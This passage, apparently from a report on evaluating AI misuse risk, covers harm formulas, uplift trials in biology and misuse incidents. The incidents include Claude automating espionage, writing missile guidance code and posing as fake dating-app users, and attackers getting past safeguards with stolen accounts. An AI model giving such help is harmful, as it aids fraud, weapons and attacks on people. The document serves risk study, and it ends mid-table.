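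Accepted methods for measuring uplift are still under discussion. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide in November, with comments open until February 2027. ("SI" is short for super intelligence.)

### A simple model of expected harm

The conditions can be combined in a formula:

expected harm = N × a × p × L

N is the number of people who might commit the crime, a is the share of them who try, p is their chance of success, and L is the loss per success. The evaluator calculates the harm from these values once without the AI and once with it. The difference is the added harm, which is the marginal risk expressed in money.

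The figures in this table are invented, and each person tries at most once a year:

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and easier access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible fraudsters | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who try | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Loss per success | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $20,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Added harm | | $30,000 | $80,000 |

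The $80,000 is more than the sum of the two separate effects. Better messages alone add $30,000, and twice as many attempts at the old success rate would add $20,000. The other $30,000 arises because the better messages also raise the success rate of the 100 extra attempts. An evaluator who studies success rates but not the number of attempts will miss this combined effect.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), researchers at SaferAI and other organisations, use a similar formula for computer crime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. They call the change in the chance of success efficacy uplift, which is 5% / 2% = 2.5 in the fraud example. Volume uplift, the change in the total number of attempts, is 2, so together they multiply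 the harm by five. AI might also let attackers go after richer or better-defended victims, which Murray and colleagues call target uplift. If the average loss doubled to $20,000, the yearly harm would double to $200,000.

They divide the credit between factors by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

share of a factor = ln(its increase) / ln(total increase)

The better messages account for 57% of the fivefold increase (ln 2.5 / ln 5), and the extra attempts account for the other 43%. When some factors fall, Murray and colleagues divide by the sum of the absolute changes instead. No single factor contributed most in all nine kinds of attack they modelled. A capability test is most directly relevant to the chance of success, so it may miss much of the change.

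Safeguards need one more term. Suppose only a share q of the people who try can get the AI to help them. The rest still try without it, so:

expected harm = N × a × [(1 − q) × p without AI + q × p with AI] × L

If safeguards stop four out of five people, q is 20%, the average chance of success is 2.6%, and the added harm falls from $30,000 to $6,000. This assumes that the people who get past the safeguards are typical. They may well be the most skilled or persistent. If so, the safeguards prevent less harm than the formula implies.

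Society's defences mostly affect p and L, and AI can improve those defences too. Suppose banks use the same technology to spot suspicious payments, and the fraudsters' chance of success with AI falls to 1.5%. The yearly harm would then be $15,000, less than before the AI existed, even though the model still writes excellent scam messages.

An average can also hide how bad the worst case is. Three extra frauds of $10,000 each have the same expected cost as a one-in-10,000 chance of a $300 million disaster, but few governments would treat them alike. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount.

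### Retries and long chains

Some people who misuse AI don't need it to be reliable. Tern found the flaw on all five attempts in only 20% of the programs. This inconsistency is a serious drawback for a company that wants every program checked, but a criminal may need only one flaw in one program.

If a misuser can recognise a success and try again, the useful measure is the chance of at least one success (pass@k). For a system that succeeds 5% of the time, over 50 attempts, it is:

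1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

A misuser who can't check anything until the end needs every step to work, as with pass^k. For ten steps in a row:

0.90^10 = 35%

0.99^10 = 90%

Raising a system's reliability from 90% to 99% per step greatly improves the chances of someone running a long, unchecked operation, so it could make the system more dangerous in that setting. It would make little difference in crimes where people can retry.

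These calculations assume that attempts and steps are independent. If the system always succeeds or always fails on a given task, like System A in the earlier example, 50 tries are no better than one. But in a chain, dependence usually raises the chance of success. If the ten steps tend to succeed or fail together, the whole chain will work more than 35% of the time, and in the extreme case 90%. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for the chance of completing each step given that the previous one succeeded. An attacker who has managed the first step is probably skilled or facing a weak target, so the second is likely to go better than average.

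A user's ability to check the system's work matters as much as the system's reliability. If the person with the ten-step plan can check each step and repeat it once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The chance of completing the plan rises from 35% to 90%, the same as with a system that is right 99% of the time on the first try.

Retrying is also less attractive when failures have consequences, and even a small chance of being caught on each attempt can deter someone who needs dozens of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a 5% chance of getting the person caught, and a 90% chance of neither. Over 50 attempts, the chance of succeeding before being caught is about 50%, compared with 92% if there were no risk of being caught.

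### Open weights and hosted access

A company that hosts a model runs it on its own computers, and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

A model's host can refuse requests, watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts and fix weaknesses. None of this works on a copy that a user has downloaded, and the user can also train away the copy's refusals. In the fraud example, q could be 20% for a hosted model and close to 100% for the same model with open weights, at least among people who can run it.

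Hosted safeguards fail too, and NIST describes them as often brittle. But a host can limit how long a failure lasts. Suppose a trick gets around a hosted model's safeguards for one month before the company blocks it. If fraud attempts are spread evenly over the year, the added harm is one-twelfth of $30,000, or $2,500. With open weights, the added harm would be the full $30,000 in the first year and would continue afterwards. (Criminals who hear about the trick may hurry to use it, so the $2,500 is probably too low.)

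Open weights also have drawbacks for people who want to misuse a model. A large model needs expensive computers and some skill to set up, and an amateur may find it easier to trick a hosted chatbot. Defenders can also download the model, study it and build tools with it. Whether openness increases harm in a particular case depends on whom the host's safeguards were stopping and whether those people can already get a similar model.

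NIST recommends that testers consider every level of access a malicious person might have, from sending requests to holding the weights, and find the lowest level at which an attack succeeds. Testers should try the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product. Serious elicitation of an open model has to include further training, since nothing prevents a misuser from training the model further.

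*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's announcement of the second draft, said the guidance now applied to open models in proportion to their risk. NIST has since evaluated open-weight models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. A bottleneck assessment is especially useful for such models. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, it can show that risk is low without relying on safeguards if the key bottlenecks would remain even after the developer shared the model widely.

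Theft can turn a hosted model into an open one. NIST distinguishes unauthorised access, such as stealing the weights, from unauthorised use, such as a customer tricking the model into breaking its rules. If a model is safe only because it is secret, NIST advises developers not to build it until they have adequately addressed the risk of theft.

### Four hard cases

This example compares a strong system that few people can use with a weak one that anyone can run. It again assumes 100 attempts a year, a 2% chance of success and $10,000 per success. The strong system raises the chance to 40%, but only one of the 100 fraudsters can get it. The weak system raises the chance to just 3%, but everyone can use it and it doubles the number of attempts.

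| | Successful frauds per year | Expected harm | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | $20,000 | |
| Strong system, one user | 2.38 | $23,800 | $3,800 |
| Weak system, open to all | 6 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Strong system after a leak | 40 | $400,000 | $380,000 |

The weak system does over ten times as much damage as the strong one, although the strong one would score much higher on any capability test. The last row shows why a developer might still spend more to guard the strong system. If its weights leak and all 100 fraudsters get it, the added harm is a hundred times larger.

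The ranking can also reverse without a leak. Suppose the strong system enables a crime that costs $10 million, and the weak one doesn't help with it. One user with a 40% chance of success then adds $4 million in expected harm, a hundred times as much as the weak system does. A small number of users is therefore little reassurance when a single success would be catastrophic.

Tern helped novices find no more flaws than a search engine did, but it let specialists find them in half the time. Suppose 20 criminal specialists each attempt five break-ins a year and succeed 10% of the time, for a total of ten successes. If finding flaws takes up nearly all their time, Tern lets them make ten attempts each, and the total rises to 20. Their success rate hasn't changed, so a study that compared only success rates would find no uplift.

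Amateurs may never have attacked a certain kind of industrial site because they wouldn't know how to begin. In that case the baseline harm is zero, so the increase from AI assistance can't be expressed as a multiple. It can still be expressed in dollars, but Murray and colleagues point out that an estimate of the number of attackers is harder to justify when there have never been any.

A capable AI system could lower an attacker's chance of success, at least until the attacker learns when to ignore it. Attackers may trust its bad advice or waste time correcting it, and skilled attackers have more to lose in this way than beginners do.

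### Whether anyone can estimate these quantities

Critics can fairly object that the formula needs numbers nobody has. There is no register of fraudsters to count, and no benchmark measures how many people would take up a crime if it became easier.

Murray and colleagues tried to supply such numbers for nine kinds of computer attack, ranging from scam emails by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Their six-step procedure, described more fully in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), starts by choosing the kinds of attack and breaking each into the factors in the formula. The third step is to estimate the yearly economic damage without useful AI, based on crime data and expert review. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve certain tasks from two security benchmarks. A computer repeatedly draws a value for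 each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values, which gives a spread of possible totals.

The procedure takes a lot of expert time. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to provide about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts and had one human specialist look for implausible values.

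The results suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimate fell. The simulated experts' responses included the possibility that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the average by itself. The decrease may therefore be due more to the method than to a real reduction in expected damage. The modelling produced no clear evidence that AI would help ransomware groups move from small companies to large ones.

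The human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. One expert, apparently without noticing, gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies the estimates together, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

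Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Besides the disagreements, they assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI and didn't model how defenders would respond. Both choices probably raise the estimates. They think the results are more useful for setting priorities, and that published numbers at least let experts see exactly where they disagree.

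That is a reasonable defence, because people who refuse to estimate these quantities still have to make decisions that depend on them. A developer who releases a model because it is below a capability threshold assumes that the number of attackers and the losses are small enough for that threshold to be safe. Writing the assumption down lets other people challenge it, even though it remains just as uncertain.

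Rough ranges are enough for some decisions. Suppose an evaluator of the fraud model knows only that there will be 50 to 500 attempts a year and that AI will raise the chance of success from 2% to somewhere between 3% and 8%. The added harm is then between $5,000 and $300,000 a year. A safeguard that prevents all of it is worth buying at $2,000 a year and not at $1 million, wherever the true figures fall within these ranges. At $50,000, the decision depends on where they fall, so the evaluator needs better information. Counting attempts would narrow the range more than another capability test would, because the number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of ten and the improvement in success by a factor of six.

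Some unknowns also cancel out. If AI changes only the chance of success, raising it from 2% to 5%, then harm rises by a factor of 2.5 whether there are a hundred fraudsters or a million. This ratio is enough to compare two models that the same people would use for the same crime, but not to judge whether the crime is worth worrying about. The comparison fails if one of the models attracts new criminals.

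NIST recommends that developers keep a record of how their past risk assessments compare with what happened after similar models were released. Over time, this record would show whether the assessments are reliable. But the comparison requires data on failed attempts at misuse as well as successful ones. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish little about their failures, and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

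## What trials and incidents show about misuse

Murray and colleagues had to ask experts how much AI would raise an attacker's chance of success. An uplift trial measures this kind of change directly, by comparing people who have the AI with people who don't. Records of real misuse provide information that a trial can't, such as who tries to misuse AI and why, but they cover only detected cases.

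### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners learn to pick locks. If volunteers could choose whether to use it, the most determined ones might do so, and they would probably have opened more locks even without it. The researchers therefore randomly assign people to use the chatbot or go without it, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start.

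The control group can use tools that people already have, such as search engines and instructional videos. If the control group had no help, the researchers would credit the chatbot with things a beginner could have learned from a video. They also define success in advance, for example as opening three particular locks within a week. Otherwise they could wait for the results and report whichever measure made the chatbot look most effective.

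The trial also needs enough participants. If the chatbot doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, researchers with 20 people per group can expect two successes without the chatbot and four with it, a difference that often arises by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect (a power of 80%), they would need about 200 people per group.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit, ran the largest public trial of AI and novices in a biology laboratory from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were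 in biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The control group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The only laboratory training they received was in safety, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

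The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, so a group couldn't look better just because its weaker members had left.

| | AI and internet | Internet only | p-value |
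|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, and the p-value for the main outcome was far above that.

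Growing cells was the only task on which AI seemed to improve the success rate. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. But the researchers compared success rates on four tasks. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there was a 19% chance that at least one difference would look significant.

Hong and colleagues also recorded 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. The researchers then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, it can suggest a modest benefit but can't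 confirm one.

### What a non-significant result shows

A non-significant result doesn't show that AI made no difference. On the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events. The respondents' forecasts of 12% and 27% were also too high. At the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling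 of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

The absolute numbers are more informative. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate for such novices with AI was very probably below 13%. In mid-2025, even models without safety classifiers didn't enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks. A modest relative increase in the success rate could still matter if many people tried.

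The trial is also out of date. The AI group used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Public models have become much more capable since then, as METR's time horizons show. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic can't give the same assurance about its current models.

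*Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by the research organisation GovAI, recommends new trials about every six months. Active Site's results came out six months after the last session, so even trials at that pace would describe models that developers had already replaced. GovAI also points out that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Active Site's trial could overestimate them because it supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, but it could also underestimate them because someone with more practice in using AI might get more out of it than these participants did.

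### Why written tests gave a different answer

Models from the same period did far better on written questions. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The AI group in the laboratory could use o3.

Novices also improved a great deal when the work itself was on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of written and coding problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. Another 47 with programming experience each worked under one condition. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper describes this as "4.16×" more accurate, but the figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose about three and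 a half times.)

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. However, the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that a novice with AI could replace an expert who also has it.

Both studies used models of about the same strength, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. A benchmark question already describes the problem in the right technical terms. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which details to mention or notice when the answer is wrong. Even on Zhang and colleagues' written problems, the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them.

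Laboratory work also takes skill with one's hands and eyes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that untrained people more often lack skill than knowledge. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Heavier AI users in that trial were no more successful at growing cells, so participants didn't seem to fail simply because they used AI too little.

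Finally, AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, which more than half of the control group could do without it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the control group but was no more likely to request the right ones. As in the earlier example of a four-step fraud, help with the easier steps may have done little to raise the chance of finishing.

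A trained biologist could ask better questions than a novice and catch more of the errors. GovAI therefore wants researchers to pilot trials of how much AI helps experts, though these will be harder to design and run. Smaller studies have also mostly tested novices. Zhang and colleagues mention internal trials at Anthropic in which two earlier Claude models notably helped novices with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, but they note that previous uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

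### Who misuses AI

Several AI developers publish reports about people they have caught misusing their models. These cases come from Anthropic's report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026:

| Who | Purpose | Existing skill | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Spying on Ukrainian and European governments | High | Automated much of the operation and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data |
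| Lone French-speaking activist | Attacks on political parties and media | Unclear | Developed and tested attack code |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Guided rockets and missiles | Had rocket hardware and the expertise to build with it | Wrote guidance software in place of human programmers |
| App studio in China | Dating apps with fake users | Commercial app developers | Built the apps and wrote as thousands of invented people |
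| Virologists and toxin researchers | Research with both medical and military uses | Professional scientists | Ranged from clerical help to drafting an entire grant application |

Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. The same work on how a virus evades the immune system can lead to a vaccine or a more dangerous virus, and a developer who sees only the requests often can't tell which one the researcher wants.

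The Active Site trial tested beginners, whereas the people in the weapons and biology cases already had training, equipment and colleagues. These cases fit CSIS's argument that capable actors may gain the most from AI, but they don't prove it, since professionals may have more reason to ask about such work.

### New abilities or faster work

In most of these cases, Claude seems to have made existing kinds of work faster or larger in scale. Over two weeks, the dating apps' fake users sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Matching that pace would take about 170 people, each writing 1,000 messages a day. The studio still had to pay real people to make live video calls, which Claude couldn't do and which convinced victims that the service was genuine.

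Developers' earlier reports describe similar gains. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to do its existing work more efficiently and without errors. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers in late 2025 became more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malicious software.

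Some newer cases may involve abilities that the attackers didn't have before. In May 2026, Google announced that it had for the first time found an attacker with an exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop for a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this. By September, Google was warning that advanced attackers had begun to use AI agents for more autonomous operations (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*).

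Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. It reports that a French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw, and that the attack worked against at least four websites. In another case, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. The group used Claude to search for flaws around the clock and found several that were previously unknown.

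These incidents are strong examples of what people can do with AI, but they have no control group. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so that student was not a novice. To know whether Claude gave the group a new ability, an investigator would have to know what its members could have done with ordinary tools in the same time.

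Influence campaigns show the limits of AI's help more clearly, because they still need readers who trust them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation that was built around a fake think tank but appears to have reached only small audiences.

Two campaigns that OpenAI reported in October were more serious. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated them 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity and that they were the first it had considered high-impact. The Iranian operators used invented journalists to place articles in real news outlets. The Russian operators recruited people in Latin America to do research for a fake institute, apparently without telling them who was behind it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports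 that much of what the institute published seems to have been these employees' own work and not AI-generated. Both groups seem to have got past the bottleneck by using the credibility of real people and publications.

### A larger sample of attackers

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) measures how common different kinds of misuse were, which individual cases can't show. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for computer-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of them had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malicious software, so most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. Only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

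The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28) and accounted for about 8% of its variation. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker's skill is now a poor guide to how much AI helps them.

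The score adds up ratings of the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. It doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't compare the result with what the same person could have done alone. The way accounts entered the sample may also have weakened the correlation. If Anthropic notices amateurs mainly when they do something serious, the amateurs in its data will look more dangerous than amateurs in general.

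### What the records leave out

Selection can distort incident records in opposite directions. Suppose 900 amateurs and 100 professionals misuse a company's model. The company detects half of the amateurs, who do little to hide, but only one in ten of the professionals. Its files then contain 450 amateurs and 10 professionals, so professionals seem to make up about 2% of misusers instead of 10%. If the company then publishes its 12 most striking cases, including all ten professionals, they will make up 83% of the published cases.

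Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable ones it found, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because they had enough detail about them, and acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%. A developer also sees only its own service. It can't observe someone who runs an open-weight model at home, and it may see only part of an operation that uses several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some attackers do use several.

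Companies also decide what to publish about themselves. They can use a dramatic case to advertise how powerful their model is and how well they guard it, but they have less reason to publicise a case they caught too late.

Even an honest and complete record would often not show the outcome. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally investigated weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware, so they see what somebody built but not how. Developers can see how somebody used a model, but they often have to infer the result. For example, Anthropic believes that the Yemeni group's rocket test failed, because the engineers came back to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

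### The six conditions of misuse

The Active Site trial held several conditions of misuse fixed in order to measure the effect of AI, while the incident records show those conditions varying in uncontrolled ways:

| Condition | Active Site trial | Incident records |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Paid volunteers with no harmful aim | Money, espionage, politics and war, but often unclear in biology |
| Existing skill and tools | Novices with the internet | From students to state spies |
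| Access | Supplied by the researchers | Ordinary accounts, resellers and stolen credentials |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Stopped some requests and missed others |
| Bottleneck | The harder laboratory tasks | Live video, trusted audiences and working hardware |
| Society's defences | Not tested | Seldom recorded |

In these records, banning accounts seems to delay determined users more than it stops them. After Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, the operator was back within days. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using access stolen from paying customers. Keeping a model unreleased seems to work better. A criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all failed.

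The evidence on safeguards is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models despite the safeguards. However, Anthropic reports that its classifiers confined a bird flu researcher's work to its weakest models, which it judges gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning. The company is assessing its own safeguards, but the case shows that a safeguard can make the help worse without cutting it off. The simple formula for expected harm doesn't account for such partial help, because it includes only two cases, in which people get either the AI's full help or none.

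In that formula, trials estimate the chance of success for a particular group of people, while incident records give only a minimum for the number who try, because an unknown number go undetected. To combine the two, researchers would need to run trials with the kinds of people who appear in the records. For biology, that means giving trained scientists harmless versions of laboratory work, with and without access to current models, and measuring how much time the models save and how often the scientists succeed.

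## Checklist or profile: the arguments on each side

A trial with trained scientists takes months, and a developer or regulator often has to decide sooner whether a model may go on sale. A checklist gives a quick answer. The case against relying on that answer has three premises and a conclusion:

- A list covers only the dangers that somebody thought to name.
- Harm depends on how abilities combine and on circumstances outside the model.
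- A threshold turns graded and uneven performance into a yes or a no.
- Therefore, two systems can have identical ticks and pose very different risks.

### Two systems with the same ticks

Suppose an attack on a company takes three steps: finding a flaw in its software, tricking an employee into opening a message, and moving through the network unaided. A checklist has an item for each step, and a system gets a tick for each step it completes at least half the time. System E has open weights. System F runs only on its developer's computers, and the developer closes suspicious accounts.

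| | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 60% (yes) | 90% (yes) |
| Tricking the employee | 60% (yes) | 90% (yes) |
| Moving through the network | 50% (yes) | 90% (yes) |
| Chance of completing all three steps | 18% | 73% |
| Attackers who get its help each year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Successful attacks each year | 180 | 73 |

If each attacker tries once and the steps are independent, System F is four times as likely to complete any given attack. System E still leads to more than twice as many completed attacks, because ten times as many attackers can use it. The checklist records no difference between the two systems. The three percentages show the difference in ability, but an evaluator who looked only at them would wrongly rank System F as more dangerous. A profile of abilities therefore also needs information about access.

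A defender of checklists could reply that this is just a bad checklist. With a threshold of 80%, System E would lose every tick, and an item for open weights would separate the two systems again. Such fixes work for any pair of systems once somebody has noticed how they differ. But a list of 13 capabilities, each marked yes or no, has 78 pairs and 8,192 possible results, too many for anyone to write a separate rule for each.

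With graded scores, an evaluator can calculate the effect of a combination instead of looking it up, but the calculation requires a theory of how the abilities combine, which may be wrong. For example, multiplying the three percentages makes sense for an attacker who gets one chance at each step but understates the danger from one who can retry.

Checklists can handle circumstances better than critics suggest, because an item can describe an outcome instead of just an ability. For example, the Carnegie Endowment's tripwire for chemical and biological weapons specifies who the user is and how much the advice must help. Such items take account of the actor and the bottleneck, but are much harder to test.

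The objection to thresholds also needs qualifying, because a developer eventually either releases a model or doesn't, and somebody has to turn the graded evidence into a yes or a no. Critics can reasonably object to doing this before the decision-makers have seen the scores. They can also point out that a result near the threshold is partly luck. If Tern's true success rate at finding flaws is 55%, a fresh test on 100 programs would put it below the 50% threshold about 13% of the time.

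### What lists leave out

The European Union's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of severe harm across the Union. An accompanying Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities for developers to evaluate. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well familiar benchmarks cover that list.

They took 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, label each question with everything on the list that it tests. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's agreement with human experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, out of a possible 1. Some of the results were:

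| Item on the list | Type | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | Propensity | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | Propensity | 36,258 |
| Long-horizon planning | Capability | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | Capability | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Capability | 31 |
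| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | Capability | 17 |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | Capability | 0 |
| Automated AI research | Capability | 0 |

The large numbers overstate how well these capabilities are tested. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and count only because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues think the 738 questions from TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions, are a much better test. Almost all of the 9,502 questions labelled as testing whether a model can process several kinds of data contain only text. For example, a question might describe a diagram in words.

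Some of the labels are probably wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions by subject experts, as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination. It seems to have given most of the exam the same set of labels, and the human experts checked only 30 of the exam's questions. The near-zero counts are easier to believe, because Gemini applied labels freely and still found almost no questions in those categories.

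The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues surveyed what five large developers use and found that both OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio, which tests biology. The six benchmarks they analysed did not include SecureBio or any coding tests. They acknowledge that developers commission specialised and often confidential tests from outside organisations. Their study therefore supports the claim that a developer can't satisfy the Code with well-known public benchmarks, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for the dangerous capabilities.

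Evaluators have filled some of the gaps since 2025. METR and Epoch AI now test how well models do AI research. For hacking, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and NIST has published results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. These tests give agents long tasks instead of exam questions, which is probably the only way to test abilities such as moving through a network.

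The study is often useful to critics of checklists, but part of it supports using them. Regulators had named self-replication in their list, but the six benchmarks had no questions about it. Prandi and colleagues could see this gap because they had the list to compare the questions with. A model's average score on the benchmarks would not have revealed it.

Capability profiles depend on lists too. Neither ADeLe's 18 scales nor the ten domains of the AGI definition include hacking or persuasion as an ability. With ADeLe, though, an evaluator can rate the demands of a task that nobody had in mind when the scales were written, and these ratings helped somewhat to predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks. No one has shown that the predictions extend to weapons or computer crime.

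### Removing one ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro

If capabilities are separate items, a developer should be able to remove one without changing the rest of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the later stages of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The practice covered hundreds of domains, and the company reports gains in every one.

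*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily along with its other abilities as Moonshot increased post-training, although the company had not set out to improve it. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

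Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. It succeeds if any of three attempts works, so the score is a pass@3. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives results for the predecessor and for a rival open model:

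| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
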